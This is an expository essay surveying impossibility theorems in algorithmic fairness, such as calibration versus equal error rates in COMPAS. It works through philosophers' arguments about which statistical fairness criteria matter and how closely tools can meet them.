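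Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, adds another criterion, the number of people flagged divided by the number with the outcome. Thorndike proposed this ratio for college admissions in 1971. COMPAS flagged 114 Black defendants for every 100 who were arrested again, but 88 white defendants for every 100 who were. By this measure, it was harsher on Black defendants even after accounting for different base rates.

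Miconi proves that, when base rates differ, a tool that equalises this ratio cannot also have both error rates equal across groups, nor can its flags and clearances both be equally reliable across groups, unless it makes no mistakes or gives everyone the same answer. Parts of these criteria can still hold together. In the example with 1,000 people per group and equal PPVs, the tool flags exactly as many people in each group as have the outcome, so it meets Thorndike's criterion and its false negative rates are also equal. Only its false positive rates and the reliability of its clearances differ between the groups.

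### Weaker criteria and longer lists

Calibration may be too strict a fairness criterion because it requires scores to be accurate. A tool that overstates everyone's risk to the same degree would fail it but would arguably still treat the groups alike.

*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that the conflict remains when calibration is replaced by a weaker criterion, base rate tracking, which requires the average score minus the base rate to be the same in each group. In the paper's example, two of three Asian people and one of three Hispanic people have the outcome. Scores of 2/3 for each Asian person and 1/3 for each Hispanic person are calibrated. Scores of 5/6 and 1/2 are not, but they satisfy base rate tracking because each exceeds its group's base rate by 1/6. They are still unbalanced, since an Asian person without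 the outcome has a score of 5/6 and a Hispanic person without it has 1/2.

The earlier proof needs only one change. Base rate tracking allows each group's average score to differ from its base rate by some amount d, as long as d is the same in both:

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p + d

q·y + (1 − q)·x = q + d

Subtracting one equation from the other removes d and leaves the same result as before, so y − x must be 1 unless the base rates are equal. The conflict therefore doesn't depend on the part of calibration that requires accurate scores.

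Stewart and colleagues also state that the result holds if base rate tracking uses the ratio of the average score to the base rate instead of the difference. That version needs a further exception. Suppose a tool gives a score of 0.8 to half of the people with the outcome in each group, and 0 to everyone else. The ratio is then 0.4 in both groups. The scores are also balanced, because people with the outcome average 0.4 in both groups and people without it average 0. Yet the tool is far from perfect, since it gives half of the people with the outcome a score of 0.

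Smola and Smola consider responding to the conflicts by judging a tool against a long list of criteria. In their main framework, each criterion compares two groups' averages of some quantity calculated from people's records. For equal selection rates, the quantity is 1 for anyone the tool flags and 0 for anyone else. They prove that if the groups' records differ at all, a tool that meets every criterion on a finite list will still fail another criterion of this kind. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the game's slogan about catching them all.

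For example, suppose everyone in group A has two earlier arrests, while half of group B has none and half has four. Both groups average two arrests, but 0% of group A and 50% of group B have more than three. Even if that share were equal, the groups could still differ in some other quantity, such as the share with more than three arrests and no job.

The proof represents the difference between the groups as a vector, δ, in a space with many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction, v. A criterion is met when δ has no component in its direction, written ⟨v, δ⟩ = 0. Even if every criterion on the list is met, the direction of δ is itself a criterion, and it fails by exactly the length of δ whenever the groups differ.

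Unlike the earlier theorems, which show that some criteria can't be met together when base rates differ, this one shows that meeting a list of criteria is not enough, even when base rates are equal. But it counts any difference between two groups' records as a possible source of unfairness. A lender's files might show that men are taller than women on average, and few people would think the difference made its lending unfair.

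If people can agree on a limited set of quantities that matter, a finite list of fairness criteria may be enough. Smola and Smola note that d criteria can certify equality for every linear combination of d features. In their test on COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the best two criteria was too small to measure. They chose those two mathematically to capture as much variation in the data as possible, so an ordinary audit might leave more unchecked.

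### Human judgement

The proofs of these theorems require only two groups, an outcome and some set of predictions, so they apply whether or not software makes the predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues write that their theorem applies equally to human decision-makers, and Miconi makes the same point about every kind of predictor.

Suppose a county abandons its tool, and an unprejudiced judge decides which of the 2,000 people in the earlier example to detain. If, in each group, 60% of the people detained would have been rearrested, and the judge releases 40% of all those in the group who would be rearrested, the false positive rates will still be 40% and 17.1%. Treating people with identical records differently wouldn't avoid the problem, because the result from Kleinberg and colleagues already allows such people to receive different scores.

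The conflict is harder to see when judges decide without a tool. They seldom write down a probability, so nobody can check whether their estimates are calibrated. People who are detained also have little opportunity to commit another offence outside jail, so the records don't show which detentions were unnecessary. This second problem affects tools too if judges detain the people the tools flag.

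Miconi warns against using the theorems to excuse real discrimination, since a predictor that must look biased on some measure can also be biased in mathematically avoidable ways. Suppose the judge needlessly detained 300 people in group A instead of 200, and changed nothing else. Group A's false positive rate would rise from 40% to 60%, and only 50% of its detentions would be correct, compared with 60% in group B. The difference in base rates doesn't force this gap in correct detentions, so the judge would need another explanation for it.

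## Which of the conflicting criteria does fairness require?

The theorems create a moral dilemma only if fairness requires all the conflicting criteria. If it requires calibration but not equal false positive rates, a court that uses a calibrated tool with unequal false positive rates hasn't sacrificed any fairness. Philosophers have therefore tested the criteria one at a time, mostly by looking for a clearly fair system that violates the criterion, since one such case would show that fairness doesn't require it.

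### Coins in two rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden imagines that everyone in a population gets a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm predicts whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on each person's coin as their risk score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. For simplicity, suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as the chances on their labels.

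| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People who get heads | 9 + 1 = 10 of 20 | 6 + 4 = 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 / 10 = 30% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 / 10 = 10% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| False positive rate / false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4 / 20 = 20% | 8 / 20 = 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 9 / 12 = 75% | 6 / 10 = 60% |
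| Share of tails predictions that are right | 7 / 8 = 87.5% | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 12 / 20 = 60% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
| Predicted heads / actual heads | 12 / 10 = 1.2 | 10 / 10 = 1 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the one fact that matters, and predicts as well as anyone could. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair, even though it violates ten of the eleven listed criteria. It satisfies calibration because, in both rooms, among people with the same score, the share who get heads equals that score.

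Both rooms have a base rate of 50%, so unequal base rates can't explain the differences. Room A's coins are heavily biased, which makes them easy to predict, while all of room B's are close to even. An error rate averages over easy and hard cases, so it depends on how many of each a group has, even when the algorithm treats every case the same way.

This example leaves open whether fairness requires calibration. Hedden argues that it does, because the same miscalibrated score would be different evidence about people in different groups. But Hedden adds that fairness may require only the weaker version of calibration, in which the risk needn't match the score.

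*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. The label on a coin describes that coin alone, and anyone could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. A lender can't watch an applicant take out the same loan a thousand times, so a machine learning model has to predict from what other people did. Hertweck and colleagues accept Hedden's conclusion for predictions like those about the coins, but argue that fairness might still require some of the other criteria when a model predicts what one person will do from data about others.

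In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher answers by changing the example slightly. Suppose a factory makes coins in batches, every coin in a batch has the same chance of landing heads, and each coin's label is based on tosses of other coins in its batch. The algorithm relies on data about other coins and still seems fair, so the use of such data can't be what makes error rates matter. But the coins in a batch are alike, whereas two borrowers with identical files may not be, so a careful borrower whose file looks like a careless borrower's has a complaint that nobody in the coin example has.

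### One score, many groups

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges the claim that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups and a tool can be calibrated for some of them but not for others. In Hu's example, everyone in eight groups of equal size has a score of 8 out of 10. The table gives the share of each group that has the predicted outcome.

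| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |
| All four groups | 92.5% | 67.5% |

Every row averages 80%, so the tool is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Among people with her score, the risk is 80% for white people, 67.5% for women and 70% for white women of her age. A judge can't tell from calibration which figure applies to her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

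Checking more groups helps, but no imperfect tool can be calibrated for every group, because one possible group consists of exactly the people it gets wrong. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right reference class for each person could look up that person's risk directly and would not need calibration.

A defender of calibration could reply that it protects groups rather than individuals. Hu thinks this is little comfort to Emily. It's also unclear what receiving a score "as a woman" would mean when the tool combines many facts about her.

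*The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness* (Stewart 2024) compares criteria by what each would require if it had to hold for every possible group, including groups of one. Calibration would require perfect prediction. Equal error rates, in the version for scores, would require only that everyone with the same outcome get the same score. A tool could do that by giving everyone 0.5, or even by giving people who will reoffend lower scores than people who won't. Stewart concludes that perfect prediction is enough for fair assessment, but that treating like cases alike in this sense is not.

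Hu's argument shows that calibration guarantees less than many of its defenders suggest. It is weaker against the claim that miscalibration is unfair. If a score of 8 goes with a much lower risk for women than for men, a judge who knows this and still reads both scores the same way will overstate the risk that many women pose. But anyone who says fairness requires calibration still has to say for which groups, and an example with only two rooms doesn't help answer that question.

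### The case against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, agrees with Hedden about calibration but starts from decisions. Any procedure that relies on imperfect predictions exposes people to mistakes. Long argues that a fair one gives proper weight to the interests of everyone at risk, and does so through its threshold for acting. In the simplest model, each of the four possible results has a value: TP for a true positive, FP for a false positive, TN for a true negative and FN for a false negative. Detaining a defendant is then the better choice if the risk is above

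p* = (TN − FP) / [(TN − FP) + (TP − FN)].

Suppose a correct decision has a value of 0, a needless detention −4 and a mistaken release −1. The threshold for detention is then 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. If the values of the two errors were swapped, it would be 0.2.

The formula for the threshold doesn't include base rates, so if mistakes are equally bad for both groups, the threshold should be the same for both. Long sees many reasons to think that detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities. If it does, that greater harm, rather than a difference in base rates, might justify a higher threshold for them.

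Miscalibration is unfair on this view because it has the same effect as an unjustified difference in thresholds. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants, and a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone with an 8. The judge is in effect using a lower risk threshold for Black defendants. Equalising false positive rates when base rates differ also requires different thresholds, whether or not mistakes harm one group more.

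Long illustrates the point with a course with two sections of 30 students each. In the first section, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| A papers that wrongly get a B | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 2 / 20 = 10% | 4 / 10 = 40% |

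Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that A papers were four times as likely to get a B in section 2 as in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have judged his paper in the same way there. Filbert can object to the wrong grade, Long argues, but not to the procedure as unfair to his section. Long then imagines that the teacher marks section 1 slightly more harshly, giving 12 Bs there, 3 of them wrongly. The share of A papers that get a B in section 1 rises to 15%, still well below the share in section 2, but Filbert is now better off in section 2.

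This argument assumes that Filbert's paper would look the same in either section. Suppose section 2 had a faulty printer that made some A papers look worse than they were. Every number in the table could stay the same, and the teacher's Bs could be equally reliable in both sections, but Filbert would have good reason to wish he had been in section 1. Long's conclusion is therefore safest when belonging to a group doesn't distort the evidence about its members. Hedden's coins also meet this condition, since being in a room doesn't change a coin. Hedden acknowledges that race and gender influence what people's records contain.

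One of Long's two further arguments is that equal false positive rates can harm the group they are meant to protect. If a programme gave cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest, equalising the rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk got the money.

The other explains why equal false positive rates seem attractive. If organisers know that 50 men and 100 women are suitable for a trip with 120 places, a fair lottery gives each of them a 20% chance of missing out. Equal false positive rates look like an equal lottery for harmless defendants, but a court doesn't know which defendants are harmless, so it can only weigh the risk of each kind of mistake.

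Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. Detaining a large share of a community's harmless members may damage the whole community, which would make each further mistake worse. A gap between groups' rates can also indicate miscalibration. COMPAS predicts arrests, and if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, scores calibrated for arrest will overstate how likely Black defendants are to commit crimes. Long would correct the scores. Equalising error rates might move decisions in the same direction here, but for the wrong reason.

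### Defences of error rates

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, also starts from the costs of mistakes, but argues that calibration is the wrong kind of measure for fairness. Equally reliable scores help people decide what to believe, whereas fairness is usually about what they do. Suppose a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. On the same evidence, the juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because the costs of a mistake differ. A wrongful criminal conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal.

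Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that applied this standard to white defendants and a harsher one to Black defendants would be discriminating. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, Black defendants' false positive rate is 1.6 times their false negative rate, while white defendants' false positive rate is about half their false negative rate, which at first looks like a double standard.

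But the ratio also depends on who is in each group. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court using the same standard of proof should release far more of them than of 100 carefully chosen suspects. In Hedden's example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although nobody has applied a double standard. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfairness in itself.

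The sign points to two possible problems. The data may be wrong, as when arrests reflect policing as well as crime, or they may be accurate but result from an earlier injustice. Suppose people who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend, and a parole board counts the abuse against them. Even if the prediction is correct, the board is treating them worse because they were wronged. Hellman calls this compounding injustice, and thinks it gives decision-makers a reason to hesitate before using the data.

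Hellman would prefer to make the tool more accurate, since fewer mistakes also mean smaller gaps between groups. A model could use race to decide which other facts to consider. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. Hellman distinguishes this from setting a different cut-off for each race, which would treat people with the same estimated risk differently.

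Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a prediction can be unjust even before anyone acts on it, a view Stewart describes as a special notion of "predictive justice". They hold that a model is open to moral criticism if it works less well for a systematically disadvantaged group, whatever its effects. The coin example doesn't refute this view, because although the algorithm makes twice as many mistakes in room B, the people there are not a disadvantaged group.

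Hellman gives the example of a professor who mixes essay and multiple-choice questions in a way that makes an exam less accurate for men. Hellman thinks nobody can tell whether this is unfair to men without knowing whether the mistakes raise or lower their grades, since the exam may be giving good grades to men who haven't learned the material. Prepared men would then find it harder to stand out, but so would prepared women. If Hellman is right, a gap in accuracy isn't enough to show which group, if either, has been wronged.

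The philosopher David Gray Grant defends equalized odds as a requirement of fair procedures, though Stewart notes that he modifies it. Grant classifies people by what was already true when the decision was made, such as whether a defendant posed a high risk, rather than by what they later do. In the coin example, everyone with a label above 0.5 is likely to get heads, so the algorithm classifies everybody correctly. Both error rates are then zero in both rooms, and the example no longer counts against equalized odds.

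Grant worries that disadvantage creates misleading evidence. A defendant who poses little risk may be out of work because there are few jobs nearby, and a tool that treats unemployment as a warning sign will make that defendant look dangerous. This problem affects some groups much more than others. But nobody can observe how much risk a person really posed, so an auditor can't calculate the error rates in Grant's version from arrest records. The revised criterion can also still conflict with calibration.

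### Revised criteria

Benjamin Eva proposes base rate tracking as an alternative to calibration. It requires average scores to differ between groups by exactly as much as base rates do. Eva's moral idea, as quoted by Hu, is that any difference in how an algorithm treats two groups "needs to be justified by a corresponding difference" in their behaviour.

This can detect something that weak calibration misses. Suppose 10% of a lender's borrowers default in one neighbourhood and 8% in another, with no difference between Black and white borrowers in either. The lender gives everyone in the first neighbourhood a score of 0.8 and everyone in the second 0.2. Each score corresponds to the same risk for both races, so the scores satisfy weak calibration. But if 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants live in the first neighbourhood, their average scores are 0.68 and 0.32, a gap of 36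 percentage points, while their default rates of 9.6% and 8.4% differ by only 1.2 points.

Eva also gives an example to show that fairness doesn't require calibration. An insurer scores drivers by their credit rating alone, and the four groups are the same size.

| Driver | Accident rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
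| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Among drivers with a score of 5%, old drivers are safer than young ones, so the score is relatively harsh on old drivers. Among drivers with a score of 10%, young drivers are safer, so the score is relatively harsh on them. But the two groups have the same average score, 7.5%, and the same average accident rate, 3.75%. Eva concludes that the insurer treats neither age group unfairly overall.

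Hu doubts this. An old driver with good credit gains nothing from the insurer's leniency towards old drivers with bad credit. And young drivers with bad credit get twice the score of other young drivers, although both groups have the same accident rate. Hu also argues that base rate tracking runs into the reference class problem. If we say that a white and a Black applicant should get similar scores because their groups have similar default rates, we are assuming that race is the right way to group them.

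Fleisher offers a counterexample to both calibration and base rate tracking as requirements of fairness. A city has to decide which houses to treat for lead paint, which is more common in Black homeowners' houses. Missing a house could leave children poisoned, which is worse than the expense of treating a house unnecessarily, so the system gives every house the maximum score of 10. This violates calibration, because a score of 10 corresponds to a higher risk of lead for Black homeowners than for others. It also violates base rate tracking, because the average scores are equal but the base rates aren't. Yet nobody has been treated unfairly. Fleisher also mentions a case from Grant in which a lender overestimates the risk of some Black applicants, but only those so far from the cut-off that they all get loans anyway.

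A supporter of either criterion can answer that the city's 10 is a recommendation to treat the house, not an estimate of risk. This lets the criteria remain standards for predictions, but it also means that a decision can violate them without being unfair. Stewart and colleagues proved that base rate tracking also conflicts with equalized odds.

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, instead modifies both criteria to make them more compatible, by matching people before comparing them. For example, an auditor might compare men who have two earlier arrests with women who have two, rather than all men with all women. If the matched groups have the same base rate, the theorems no longer rule out meeting both criteria.

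Fleisher objects that the method relies on idealised assumptions that real cases often don't meet, and that it shares some problems with individual fairness, which also depends on judging who is similar to whom. In the example with earlier arrests, matching would also hide any unfairness in the arrests themselves. If police arrest Black people more readily, a Black and a white defendant with two arrests each may have behaved quite differently.

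Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose Spanning, a weaker criterion that follows from calibration. They prove that a tool can satisfy both Spanning and equalized odds (equal error rates across groups) even when it is imperfect and base rates differ. People who think a given score must correspond to the same risk in every group will still want more than Spanning provides.

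### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher concludes from the number of counterexamples that no statistical criterion is necessary or sufficient for fairness. In one, a programme offers free anger-management counselling to defendants at high risk of violence. Men who don't need the counselling are offered it at a higher rate than women who don't need it, which violates equal false positive rates but seems fair. In another, a college selects white applicants by accurately predicting who will graduate and selects Black applicants at random, but admits the same share of each group. This meets the criterion of equal selection rates but is obviously unfair.

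Fleisher argues that meeting or violating a criterion is only evidence about whether a system is fair. The strength of that evidence depends on what else people know about the system and its use, such as whether a high score leads to counselling or to jail.

A criterion is weak evidence of fairness if fair and unfair systems are about equally likely to meet it. Fleisher, citing the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, points out that models are often calibrated by group when developers aim only for accuracy, so calibration may reveal little about bias. Suppose 95% of fair tools and 90% of unfair ones are calibrated, and a given tool is equally likely to be fair or unfair. Learning that it is calibrated raises the chance that it is fair from 50% to only about 51%, while learning that it is miscalibrated raises the chance that it is unfair from 50% to about 67%. A company that advertises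 its tool's calibration therefore gives little reason to trust the tool, but an auditor who finds miscalibration has good reason to investigate.

The evidence account is fairly close to the other positions. Hellman treats unequal error ratios as a sign of unfairness, and Hedden allows that violating any of the ten criteria he rejects may be some evidence of it. Fleisher differs from Hedden mainly in treating violations of calibration as only evidence too. Fleisher argues for this partly with the example of a college that gives Black applicants higher scores than their chances of graduating would suggest, to redress past injustice. Fleisher thinks this is fair, but anyone who opposes affirmative action will reject the example. The account also doesn't define fairness, so people who use it still need some other way to recognise a fair system.

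### Would people accept the same standards for human decisions?

Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, tests calibration by applying it to hiring. Suppose that, because of past discrimination, 60 of 100 male applicants are qualified for a job but only 40 of 100 female applicants are. An unprejudiced committee correctly judges 80% of the qualified applicants and 80% of the unqualified ones, whatever their sex.

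| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 48 | 32 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 8 | 12 |
| Share of "qualified" verdicts that are right | 48 / 56 = 86% | 32 / 44 = 73% |

A verdict of "qualified" is less reliable for women, so the committee fails the equivalent of calibration for yes-or-no verdicts. It could fix this by holding women to a stricter standard. Lippert-Rasmussen sees no reason of fairness to do so, and thinks many people would agree. Yet people who defend calibration in sentencing would object to a court that behaved like this committee. Lippert-Rasmussen derives three claims that can't all be true:

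- A lack of calibration isn't unfair bias in hiring.
- Hiring and sentencing don't differ in this respect.
- A lack of calibration is unfair bias in sentencing.

Lippert-Rasmussen is confident that the same standard should apply to algorithms and to people, but less sure which claim to give up. He leans towards rejecting the third, at least in some cases where base rates differ.

Defenders of calibration could reject the first claim instead. Hedden considers a version of the coin example in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. The only way to give calibrated scores is to judge people by their room. If fairness can't require both calibration and blindness to group membership, Hedden is inclined to give up blindness. In hiring, this could mean rating a woman below a man with an identical application because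 fewer women are qualified. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Hinsch points out in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that it need not involve objectionable attitudes or false beliefs, but many people would still consider it a plain case of sex discrimination.

A third option is to reject the second claim, on the grounds that a risk score gives a probability, while a committee that calls someone qualified does not. A court that reads "60%" is entitled to expect about 60% of people with that score to be arrested again. This would explain why a tool should be calibrated and a committee needn't be, but the reason would concern accurate labelling more than fairness between groups.

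### Predictions, decisions and fairness itself

Some of these disagreements are partly about whether to judge a prediction or a decision. Hedden judges predictions and accepts that people can use a fair prediction unfairly, while Hellman judges what people do with predictions. They could agree that a calibrated score is a fair forecast and that a parole board shouldn't keep people in prison because they suffered abuse as children. The dispute over the city's lead-paint scores also depends on whether a score of 10 is a forecast or an instruction.

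Some doubt that forecasts and decisions are easy to separate. Lazar and Stone hold that forecasts can be unjust in themselves. Stewart reports a more common view, that studying forecasts is enough because any bias in them will carry over into decisions.

Long and Grant are both judging decision procedures, so their disagreement is about fairness itself. For Long, a fair court weighs each defendant's interests properly given its evidence. Grant thinks a court can do this and still be unfair, if the evidence makes harmless people in one group look dangerous more often than harmless people in another. Eva and Hu both discuss predictions, but they disagree about whether lenient scores for some members of a group can offset harsh scores for others. The puzzle about hiring also remains even if everyone considers only decisions, because hiring committees and sentencing courts both make them.

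With better records, fewer harmless people would look dangerous, so Long's and Grant's views would differ less in practice. Better records still wouldn't settle what a court owes a harmless defendant whose record looks bad.

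## Do the theorems make fair decisions impossible?

A court might reasonably want to give its judges calibrated scores and have equal error rates across groups of defendants. The theorems show that it can't do both exactly unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. They don't establish how close the court could come, what it would have to give up to get there, or whether it is predicting the right outcome.

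### How close a tool can come

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which each of the three conditions may fail by a small proportion ε. With ε = 0.05, for example, the average score of people without the outcome could be about 5% higher in one group than in the other. A tool that meets all three conditions this loosely must still be near one of the two exceptions. Either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

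f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

A tolerance of 1% gives f = 0.105, and a tolerance of 5% gives f = 0.318. In ProPublica's figures, the base rates differ by 12 percentage points, or 0.12. That gap is larger than f at 1%, so people who are rearrested would need an average score of almost 0.9, far beyond what COMPAS can do. At 5%, the gap is smaller than f, so the theorem rules nothing out.

That doesn't make a 5% tolerance easy to meet, because f is only a rough limit. For a calibrated tool, the averages obey an exact rule. If p is a group's base rate and y is the average score of people with the outcome, people without it average

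x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If y is the same for Black and white defendants, x is 1.63 times as high for Black defendants at ProPublica's base rates, however accurate the tool is. With y = 0.6, x is 0.42 for Black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants, a gap of 16 percentage points. With y = 0.9, the values are 0.11 and 0.07, a gap of about 4 points. Greater accuracy shrinks the gap without changing the ratio, so a tool can look nearly fair when judged by the gap even though the ratio is no better than before.

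Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value (PPV) that are mathematically possible for two groups, in steps of one percentage point. With no tolerance, they found 3,640 combinations, all for groups with equal base rates. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, they found 199,314. At 5 points, there were still many combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50%.

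In the earlier example, a tool has a PPV of 60% and both error rates are 40% for a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%. A second group of 1,000 has a base rate of 40%. If the tool flags 260 of the 400 people in the second group who have the outcome and 212 of the 600 who don't, its false negative rate is 35%, its false positive rate is 35.3% and its PPV is 55.1%. All three are within 5 points of the first group's. This would be impossible if the second group's base rate were 30%, because keeping the PPV and false negative rate within 5 points would limit the false positive rate to at most 23%.

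Bell and colleagues then searched five real datasets, covering 16 prediction tasks, for sets of people whom a tool could select while keeping all three rates close across groups, with 30% of the selections wrong. In eight of the 16 comparisons in their main table, they found such sets whatever share of people the tool selected. In six they found them only for some shares, and in two they never did. Employment in New York, where the base rates of four racial groups ran from 42% to 50%, was one of the easy cases. A Ukrainian language exam was one of the failures, with base rates of 4.3% for female students and 10.7% for male students, which are only 6 points apart but differ by a factor of two and a half.

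These searches used people's actual outcomes, which a real tool wouldn't have. They show that suitable selections exist, but not that a model trained on people's records would find them. Somebody also has to decide what tolerance is acceptable, and a tolerance of 5 percentage points among 600 harmless defendants amounts to 30 people.

### Keeping calibration and one error rate

A court could instead give up one condition completely. In *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues showed that a calibrated tool can often equalise one kind of error, measured by average scores, but only by making predictions worse for the group it predicts more accurately.

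Suppose the base rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B. People without the outcome average 0.25 in A and 0.15 in B, and the developers have no way to improve the scores in A. To raise B's average to 0.25 without losing calibration, they can pick people in B at random and give them the group's base rate, 0.3, as their score. The share they need is

(0.25 − 0.15) / (0.30 − 0.15) = 2/3.

Two thirds of group B would get a score that doesn't depend on their records. The gap between the groups in the other kind of error would also widen. Before the change, people with the outcome had an average score of 0.75 in group A and 0.65 in group B. The change would lower group B's average to 0.42.

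Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other method does better, given the predictions available for group A. Another method might spread the error more evenly within group B, but the total would be at least as large. They add that most practitioners would object to choosing by coin toss whose information to withhold, particularly in medicine or criminal justice.

In some cases even this is impossible. A calibrated tool can't do worse than giving everyone the base rate, so if group A's average were above 0.3, no calibrated tool could raise B's to match it. Pleiss and colleagues ran into this limit with COMPAS. Matching the average score of Black defendants who weren't rearrested would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving them all the base rate. But on a heart disease dataset, they could equalise a weighted sum of the two errors between middle-aged and older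 patients with little change, because the groups were already nearly equal.

### Calibrated scores and equal decisions

The earlier example with base rates of 80% and 20% showed that scores can be calibrated while the flags have equal error rates. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) work out when this is possible. They prove that any set of yes-or-no decisions can come from calibrated scores with a single cut-off if, in each group, people above the cut-off have the outcome at least as often as the cut-off implies, and people below it do so less often.

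Take base rates of 50% and 30% again, with a cut-off of 0.5. A tool that wrongly flags 40% of harmless people and misses 40% of the rest in both groups fails the test, because only 39% of the people it flags in group B have the outcome. No calibrated score could put all of them above 0.5. A better tool, with both error rates at 20%, passes:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who have the outcome | 80% | 63% |
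| Unflagged people who have the outcome | 20% | 10% |

The developers can use these four percentages as the scores. They are calibrated, and a cut-off of 0.5 gives equal error rates. A judge who used a cut-off of 0.7 would flag nobody in group B, so the solution works only if the developers know roughly which cut-off people will use. Even at 0.5, flagged people in group A have a higher risk than flagged people in group B, so the tool doesn't meet predictive parity.

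Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to COMPAS with a cut-off of 0.54 and removed the gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. This does not contradict the failure that Pleiss and colleagues report, because they tried to equalise average scores. But Reich and Vijaykumar's method also changes some people's scores at random.

They also simulated a cautious lender, using a US survey to predict who would manage to pay rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. Here they equalised only the share of reliable payers who would get a loan.

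| Method | Reliable payers approved, more educated | Reliable payers approved, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate predictions | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated, with equal approval of reliable payers | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive information left out | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Equal approval cost the lender about 3%. Leaving out sensitive information, a common way of trying to be fair, cost the lender about 14% and was worse for reliable payers in both groups.

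### What constraints cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated how much meeting fairness criteria would reduce public safety in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. Using records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County, they trained a model to predict arrests for violent crime within two years, and assumed a court would detain 30% of defendants. The court would prevent as much violent crime as possible by using one risk threshold for everyone. It would then detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who weren't arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

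They then found the safest rule that met each of three criteria while still detaining 30%:

| Criterion | Share of detainees who are low-risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low-risk" here describes someone who would have been released under the single threshold. Since the number of detainees is fixed, each low-risk person in jail means that someone riskier is released. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best way to meet either of the first two criteria is to set a different threshold for each race, so meeting either one means holding people with the same risk to different standards.

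These losses are real, but they depend on the assumptions behind the calculation, which treats every detention as equally harmful. If Long is right that detention does more harm to Black defendants, a single threshold isn't the best rule even without a fairness criterion. The calculation also treats arrests as a measure of violence and detention as the only remedy, though Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention that supervision or social services might work better.

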